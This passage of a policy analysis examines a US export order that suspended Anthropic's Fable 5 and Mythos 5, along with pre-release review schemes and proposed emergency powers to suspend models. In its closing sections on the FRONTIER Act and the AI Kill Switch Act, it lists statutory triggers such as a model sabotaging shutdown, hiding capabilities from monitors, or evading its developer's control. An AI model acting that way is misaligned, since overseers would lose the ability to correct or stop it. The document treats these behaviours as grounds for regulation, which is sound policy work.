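5. The requirement stays in force until the bureau changes or withdraws it in another letter.

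Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreigner in the world.

Kessler told the committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, because the other departments must sign off on licences but not on letters. One department can therefore stop an export on its own, but an ordinary licence to resume it involves four departments. In this case, Commerce instead dropped the licence requirement after talks, first for some users and then for everyone.

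### Whether a model is controlled technology

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will be used in, or diverted to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

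In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties questioned the use of the 2018 Act and asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, on their reading, the Act requires before officials identify a technology as emerging. Kessler's testimony about how the bureau issues letters does not resolve this question, because a statute can require steps that the bureau usually omits.

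The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology. A model's weights fit this definition best. The Biden administration made a rule to control weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Lutnick's order instead applied to the models themselves. Commerce had never treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick also didn't identify any controlled item whose development, production or use requires Fable or Mythos. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996 and can't have referred to AI of this kind.

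Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers could count as technology. For example, instructions for a cyberattack might be information that someone needs to use regulated hacking software. This would help the government, because a customer plainly receives the answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter was about the models and did not mention particular answers. Most of what Fable writes also has nothing to do with hacking. To justify blocking all of it, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was in dispute.

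### Whether remote access is an export

The government's legal case is weakest in treating the use of Fable as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. It had also concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and companies have relied on those opinions ever since.

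In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now. The bill is some evidence of that, but Congress also passes laws to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have.

Commerce's best reply is that if foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions, access begins to look like a transfer of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the essay in Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. Because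 distillation takes so many questions, it would also justify a limit on heavy use more easily than a ban on any use.

The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have used an exception for software that is already widely available. That defence would have been risky, because Anthropic could hardly argue both that customers never receive the model and that it had already distributed the model widely.

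The order has a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights, because giving them the weights is probably a release. But Rozenshtein notes that these employees are among the people the company would need to fix a jailbreak.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. (An API lets other companies' software use a model.) If he is right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept both models available to its customers. But it had 90 minutes to comply and was threatened with criminal penalties, so it would not have been sensible to test that theory.

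### Whether a military-intelligence rule can reach every foreigner

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Leeds. A user in a friendly country might pass dangerous answers on to China, as the government could argue, but so might an American, and the order did not restrict Americans. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* makes this point and adds that users can easily disguise which country they are in.

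Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for fearing military use. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose. An order limited to the listed countries and anyone acting for them would have been easier to defend in court, but it might have changed little because Anthropic already barred access from China.

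Rozenshtein found the government's authority "plausible" on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter's text. Phillips-Robins and the essay in Harvard Law Review were much more sceptical after the text became public. The essay also finds the president's emergency sanctions powers an even weaker basis for the order, partly because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials".

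### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so even a perfectly targeted order would have cut off their access. On 23 June Legion sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

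MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency sanctions law. Legion also argued that Commerce had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. It sought a preliminary injunction to stop enforcement during the case.

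Spencer Fane, the firm whose lawyers represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The suit ended without a ruling on whether a model is controlled technology or whether remote access is an export, so Commerce can use the same theory again. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. It was negotiating with officials who could lift the order whenever they chose, which gave it a good reason not to sue them. The order lasted 18 days, and an order that short can easily end before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

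### A trade power used as a shutdown power

The order shut the models down only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. If a developer verified its customers' nationalities, the same kind of order would cut off foreigners but leave a dangerous model running for everyone else. An export order is therefore an unreliable way to shut down a model, even when a government has good reason to.

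The order also cut off people the government had no evident reason to exclude. The Next Web reported that the UK AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating. President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it.

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). Some observers blamed Anthropic, which had warned for years about the risks of advanced AI. Transformer accepted that a licensing regime might be necessary but called this one arbitrary because it was imposed after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic also favours a legal power to block unsafe models, so its dispute with Commerce was about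 both procedure and whether this model was unsafe.

The order worked for the government, though. In less than three weeks, the government had a new classifier and a set of promises about future models, without having to persuade Congress or a court. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary review in the president's executive order of 2 June. His remarks suggested that the bureau could send similar letters again.

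### The secret evidence

Commerce did not publish its letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the department had sent one, but the text became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Amazon's findings are still known mainly through Anthropic. On 12 June, Anthropic described a demonstration that identified a few minor flaws, and on 30 June it added that the model had also written code to exploit one. Anthropic says those flaws were already known, whereas Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, says the bypass made it possible to find unknown ones. The difference matters because defenders can already fix a known flaw.

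Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion. Good evidence of such use would be the best justification for the order, and it would also fit the military-intelligence rule if the group worked for the Chinese military.

Without the evidence, outsiders can't rule out a worse motive. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery".

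Officials are right to keep a working jailbreak secret. But the House members also asked when the government first raised its concerns, whether it had held other models to the same standard, what criteria it would use to lift the order and who would decide. They offered to hear anything sensitive in a classified session. Commerce could answer most of those questions publicly without helping an attacker. Other developers need the answers to know what might get their own models suspended.

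## Licensing and review before release

The House members who wrote to Lutnick asked what standard Anthropic's models had failed. A government that reviews models before release can set the standard first, and it doesn't have to take away a product people already rely on. Only some kinds of review also let it stop a release.

### If the developer doesn't wait

Politicians use the names for these schemes loosely. One question separates them: what happens if the developer goes ahead without an answer?

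| Scheme | What the developer does | If it goes ahead without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tells the government that it, or its model, exists | Nothing, because no answer is due |
| Notification | Tells the government about a planned release | The release is lawful once any waiting period has run |
| Voluntary review | Offers the model for testing | The release is lawful |
| Approval | Asks for a decision on one model | The release breaks the law |
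| Licence | Asks for permission to carry on an activity, such as releasing frontier models | The whole activity is unlawful |

In the American debate, "licensing" usually also covers approval of individual models. The table also shows that if the office never replies, a developer can go ahead under a notification rule but must keep waiting under a licensing rule.

De facto licensing is voluntary review in which developers behave as if they needed approval.

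### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary review. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. Commerce has only a consulting role, even though it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

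Officials had to devise a classified test of models' cybersecurity capabilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners" who get it before everyone else.

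The order gives the government up to 30 days before the developer releases a model to "other trusted partners". Summaries often describe this as up to 30 days before public release, but the order doesn't limit how long a model can stay restricted to those partners, so the public could wait much longer than a month. A draft had allowed 90 days for the review, and officials shortened the period after companies complained about delay, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

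The classified test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on model review authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the June action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of the order. That is fair as a political criticism, but the text doesn't support it. The clause limits only what that section authorises, and another clause preserves all agency powers under other laws, including export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue under it if officials took 60 days over a 30-day review.

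### The unpublished framework

A White House official said that the framework was ready by its 1 August deadline (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Three days later, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. According to Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but it was not shown to the public. The framework isn't classified, but an official told Axios that this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it "to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

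People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly.
- It leaves out open models, and says that nothing in it restricts them once they are released.
- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
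- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. This makes the tests more accurate, since late training can change what a model does. But it also pushes the review to the end of development, when it is most likely to delay the launch.

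*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall published weights. There may be practical reasons for it, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

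The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The government reached an agreement with the group that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

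Legion LegalTech, which had sued over the loss of Anthropic's models, supported the request. In a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026), it said its daily business decisions depend on whether the government could suspend a model "under criteria I cannot read".

Some of the secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them. That is a reason to hide the questions, and perhaps the threshold, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know who makes the decision, how long they have or what a developer can do if it disagrees.

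### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners, citing security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. At the time, the framework was five weeks from completion.

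OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that going along with the request was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. In public he called it "bad news". On 26 June about 20 companies got access.

The government seems to have approved those companies, though accounts differ slightly. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had shared their participation with the government, which sounds like notification. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself said customers first had to be cleared.

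Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that officials tested the model and held discussions with OpenAI executives. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the Commerce Department then signed off on a wide release. OpenAI launched the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It had said from the start that it expected a broad release within weeks and that the government supported this unless the extra testing raised concerns.

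The delay was short and ended roughly when OpenAI had expected. But nobody has published what the officials tested, whether they found anything or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result. OpenAI said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

### Whether this is de facto licensing

Critics on the left and right say that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The Center for American Progress, on the left, argues this at length. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author had predicted an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed the order, and counts GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Their claim rests on several premises, some better supported than others.

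Officials have to ask developers to hold models back. OpenAI says they asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says more models were going through the secret review by September, but a review does not necessarily involve a request to delay release.

Developers must also wait for approval when they would otherwise have released a model. Companies sometimes limit a release without a government request, as Anthropic did with an early version of Mythos in April. But Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch, so in this case the request led the company to limit the release.

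The evidence is weakest on what happens to a developer that refuses, because no developer is publicly known to have done so. OpenAI did know that Commerce had forced Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier. Kessler's later testimony about the tools his bureau could use against companies that ignore the review comes close to a threat. Just Security offers a less sinister explanation, that companies often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest. This may explain why they agreed to the August framework, but it fits the GPT-5.6 case less well because OpenAI complained about the delay.

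Finally, a licensing system should apply to everyone who does the licensed activity, but this one leaves out open models and, apparently, many companies with less advanced models.

The administration responds that the review is voluntary and the order rules out a licence. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied conducting oversight of models, saying that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The administration is right about the law, because the order would not have made an open launch on 26 June illegal, but that afternoon Commerce could have sent OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received.

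"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. The term may also describe the August framework, depending on whether a developer would face consequences for declining to take part or for releasing its model on day 31 without an answer.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make review before release compulsory.

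| | June order and August framework | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A classified test of cyber ability; reportedly closed models only | More than 10^26 operations in training; open and closed models |
| Testing | Government access for up to 30 days before release to partners | An Energy Department programme, including attacks at least as strong as expected real jailbreaks; no time limit |
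| Decision | No formal power to refuse release | No power to refuse release over a bad result; the developer gets a report |
| Penalty | None in the order | At least $1 million a day for not taking part |

The bill would forbid developers to release a model unless they take part in the programme and hand over what the energy secretary requests. They would have to take part once they take steps to start a training run, so officials could ask about a model that exists only inside the company. The June order also covers models under development, but only if the developer chooses to come forward.

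Despite the ban, the bill doesn't create a licence in the usual sense, because it sets no pass mark for the tests. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had performed very badly. The bill doesn't say whether taking part includes waiting for the tests to finish. If it does, the department could delay a model's release by testing it slowly.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into active regulation. The bill's text supports that prediction. Within 360 days the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended licensing requirements, and the programme would have to develop options as drastic as nationalisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, sees the prospect of further regulation as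 a strength. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill as a foundation for governing the technology, with only small reservations.

The bill's drafting has problems. Training compute is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less of it. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" also includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Ordinary chatbots often do that, so Congress might learn very little from a count of such incidents. A developer that earned several million dollars a day from a model could afford the minimum fine, although the bill sets no maximum.

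The bill's text has not changed since the senators introduced it. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action after the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee that same day. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The case for licensing

The best argument for licensing is that officials can find a danger before anyone gets hurt. A review before launch might have found the Fable 5 jailbreak, which was discovered in the first week after release, although extensive pre-launch testing had missed it. Review before release also does not prevent harm from models inside the company, such as the Hugging Face break-in. A licence to train or run models internally might, but officials would then be supervising research as well as products.

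A licence can also treat developers equally. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI amounted to an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported. Under a statute, every developer would know the test in advance. Opponents can reasonably answer that words such as "unacceptable risk" leave officials plenty of room to favour one company over another, but a written standard makes unequal treatment much easier for a developer to challenge.

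*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the June order has already built much of what a compulsory system would need, because it creates a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That is true if the test is sound, but outsiders can't check this while the test is classified.

### The case against it

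The most common objection is delay. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warns that the administration's restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory. The size of the effect depends on what the developer can do while it waits. If a 30-day review stops only the release, the company can keep training the next model. Each product then reaches customers a month late, but the delays don't accumulate from one model to the next. An American company with a six-month lead would keep that lead in research and have a five-month lead in released products. That loss matters, but some people would gladly accept it in exchange for a useful test. A review with no deadline would be much harder to justify.

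Licensing may also protect large companies from small ones, because a company with hundreds of lawyers can handle a long application more easily than a start-up can. The usual answer is a threshold high enough to exempt start-ups, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford the paperwork. But a threshold can't remove the advantage that secrecy creates. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A smaller company approaching the frontier has to decide whether to join a review whose terms it hasn't seen, as Semafor noted in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Publishing the framework would remove most of that advantage.

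The objection about political leverage is more serious. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, at first for the public good and later to control speech. In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worries about what happens to "politically unfavored actors". The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. No one has shown that anything like this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to detect.

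Supporters of licensing reply that a statute would reduce this leverage because it could require written reasons, a deadline and court review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to add such protections to any power to restrict models, and cites the proposed FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend models, as an early attempt. These protections would help, but a company that needs permission for its next model may still hesitate to sue over the current one.

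No test can prove a model safe, so a regulator that accepted a clean result might approve a dangerous model and lend it the government's credibility. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the government would collect evidence first and set standards later. Another option is to make licences depend on measurable safeguards. Classified tests slow scientific progress because outside scientists can't find the mistakes in them. Publishing CAISI's own results would help, but the administration reportedly told the centre to stop doing so (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

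### Legal limits in the United States

An American agency can require a licence only if Congress has given it that power, which an executive order can't supply. An old statute may not be enough either. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. An agency that tried to license all frontier models under a law written for exports would have trouble justifying this under either ruling. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

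A new statute would give an agency the authority it needs, but rulemaking would still be slow. The agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency hasn't justified. The technical threshold may be out of date by the time this process ends. Congress could expressly let the agency update the threshold within stated limits. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill instead sends every change of definition back to Congress.

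The First Amendment creates a separate difficulty. American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government ban imposed before publication, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said national security was at stake. The Court has allowed some licensing of speech under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it required the censor to decide quickly and to justify any refusal in court, and it required the court to rule promptly.

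These cases apply only if releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the source code of an encryption program was speech, and that requiring an export licence for it was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion. Weights are a harder case because people can't read them as they read code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that, even so, any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, since protections like those in *Freedman* would also help against delay and political favouritism.

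The government probably has more freedom to regulate hosted models, because it can argue that it is regulating a service and not the publication of a file. It would lose much of that freedom if it made approval depend on the political views expressed in a model's output. The August framework avoids the hardest constitutional question by leaving open models alone. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill raises that question because it would forbid developers from publishing weights until they had joined the programme.

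A system described as voluntary can still violate the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors notices about objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission couldn't ban books, but the Supreme Court still found that it was operating an unconstitutional system of prior restraint. OpenAI might have made a similar argument about GPT-5.6, though it would have had to persuade a court that releasing the model was speech. It had little reason to try, because it negotiated the model's release in 13 days.

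### What developers reveal, and what it costs them

Registration and simple notification require little information, perhaps a name, a description and a date. A developer can answer honestly with little risk of delaying its release, because the government has no decision to make.

Under the June order, the government asks companies for access to the model. Those that take part may also face probing questions about its design, its training data and the results of attacks on its safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their answers can delay the release. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities before the launch, then limited the release at the government's request. If it had shown less, it might have launched on time. But withholding information is also risky, because officials may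 hear about a danger from someone else after the launch, as happened to Anthropic.

A true licence worsens the conflict, because a developer's own test results become evidence against its application. A company that searches thoroughly for dangers may wait longer for a licence than a rival that barely searches. Regulators can reduce this problem by running the same tests on every model and penalising developers that hide results they already have, but they can't remove it, because the developer will always know more about its model than the tests reveal.

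The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the most disclosure. On request, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data, weights and details of how it trained the model. Storing this material in federal systems would give thieves another place to look for it, a risk that the Congressional Research Service also raises about the June order. Refusing to hand over the material would block the model's release, but a bad test result would not. This gives a developer thinking only about its current model a reason to be candid, but it also means giving up the power to stop a dangerous model. A developer thinking further ahead might still hold back, because the same results would shape the licensing rules that the energy secretary recommends to Congress.

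## Emergency powers to suspend a model

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, officials could learn that a model was dangerous and still have no power to stop its release. A licensing system would give them that power, but some dangers appear only after release, and others come from models that the developer never meant to release. For those cases a government needs emergency orders, which let officials temporarily suspend or limit a model before completing the usual procedure.

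No American statute expressly gives officials emergency power to suspend an AI model, so in June the Commerce Department relied on an export law instead. In July, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would create this power. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give it to the Commerce Department, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give it to the Department of Homeland Security.

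### The parts of an emergency power

Emergency powers differ mainly in eight respects:

- the trigger, meaning what must have happened or be likely to happen;
- the standard of proof, or how sure officials must be;
- the scope, meaning which models, uses and users an order can reach;
- the duration;
- the burden, meaning which side has to prove its case if the developer objects;
- the appeal, including whether the order stays in force in the meantime;
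- disclosure, or who learns of the order and the reasons for it;
- exclusivity, meaning whether other officials can still do the same thing under another law.

A weakness in one part may be tolerable if another part is strong. For example, a low standard of proof does far less damage in an order that expires after three days than in one that never expires. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic was weak in several parts, because Lutnick cited legal grounds without explaining why the restriction was necessary, set no end date and did not publish the letter.

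### Existing emergency laws

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings that involve foreign interests, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. A president could plausibly use it to stop an American developer from serving a named foreign hacking group. The Act would be a poor basis for switching off a model for Americans or stopping a developer from running a model on its own machines, because those dealings may not involve a foreign party. Its exemption for "informational materials" is another obstacle.

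The Defense Production Act lets a president secure what the government needs for national defence by making companies put government orders first, directing how they allocate materials and services, and collecting information about an industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked that order in 2025. The Act could therefore support a demand for test results. A shutdown would be harder to justify under the allocation power, because the president can use that power to control a civilian market only if the material is scarce and essential to defence.

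### The two House bills compared

| Part | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
| Standard of proof | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | A determination, with no stated standard |
| Scope | Development, release and internal use, in whole or in part | Anything from blocking one account to a full shutdown, if proportionate |
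| Duration | 45 days, then up to 90 at a time | No expiry date |
| Burden | On the commerce secretary, at a hearing in the department | Not stated |
| Appeal | A departmental hearing first; a court only after a final order | Reconsideration by the department, or an appeals court within 60 days |
| Disclosure | Congress within three days; the public once an order is final | A report to Congress with no deadline; users where practicable |
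| Exclusivity | The only federal power of its kind | None |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's first sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of these ways:

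- it gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The word "imminent" limits the secretary less than it usually would in law, where it describes a harm that is about to happen. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk can be present even if the harm is years away. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent presents that risk as soon as it has the ability. A court might require more urgency because the section is about emergencies, but a developer couldn't rely on that.

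An order would go through these steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination, then gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The secretary can skip the notice if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. It lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The department must hold the hearing and rule within 30 days of the request. It must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it.
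4. The secretary may then issue a final order, which requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding on current facts each time.
5. The developer can now go to the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The judge can overturn the order only if it is unlawful or unreasonable.

A developer could therefore lose a model for 135 days before the secretary had to justify a renewal. It could also wait up to 45 days for a judge to look at the order, unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the secretary withdrew a provisional order on day 44, no judge would rule on whether the facts had justified it. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so it could have ended without a ruling under this bill too. The bill does bar the secretary from issuing a second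 provisional order on the same facts.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office emphasises that the secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. That is true in the hearing, but the secretary may choose the officer who runs it, and the bill does not define "adequate evidence". The duty to prepare a technical assessment is also limited, because it applies only if the secretary has published methods for making one, and a provisional order can go ahead without it.

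The scope is better drafted. An order can cover particular users, uses or means of access, and it can depend on whether the developer has put specified safeguards in place. The secretary could let customers keep using a model as long as a certain filter was running, or forbid the developer to run it internally as an agent without live monitoring. Section 8 could therefore be used to impose safeguards instead of a shutdown. The order must also set out the conditions for lifting it and any fix that would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the order once those conditions are met, and must respond within 14 days if the developer asks for it to be lifted.

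Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who downloaded published weights before the order and has no connection to the developer could keep using them.

The exclusivity clause would allow federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. A developer could sue immediately over any other order made on that ground. This would prevent some uses of export controls, but an official could avoid the clause by giving a different reason. Lutnick's June letter relied on the risk of military-intelligence use, so Anthropic would have had to show that the real reason was, in substantial part, fear of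 an imminent catastrophe. The clause would have even less effect on a request such as the one OpenAI received over GPT-5.6, because the bill makes unauthorised action "unenforceable" and a developer may comply with a request without any enforcement.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to be able at all times to stop a model, cut off its users or block a particular account. This requirement would be useful even if the government never issued an order, since a company may need the same controls during an incident.

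The emergency power belongs to the secretary of homeland security, who would act through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- conduct by a model that its developer or operator did not intend kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
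- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires harm. None of the four counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses) or "other structured testing".

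The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails, so the process takes at most seven days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The blunter bill treats developers better on this point, because they could go to court on the first day instead of waiting for a final order.

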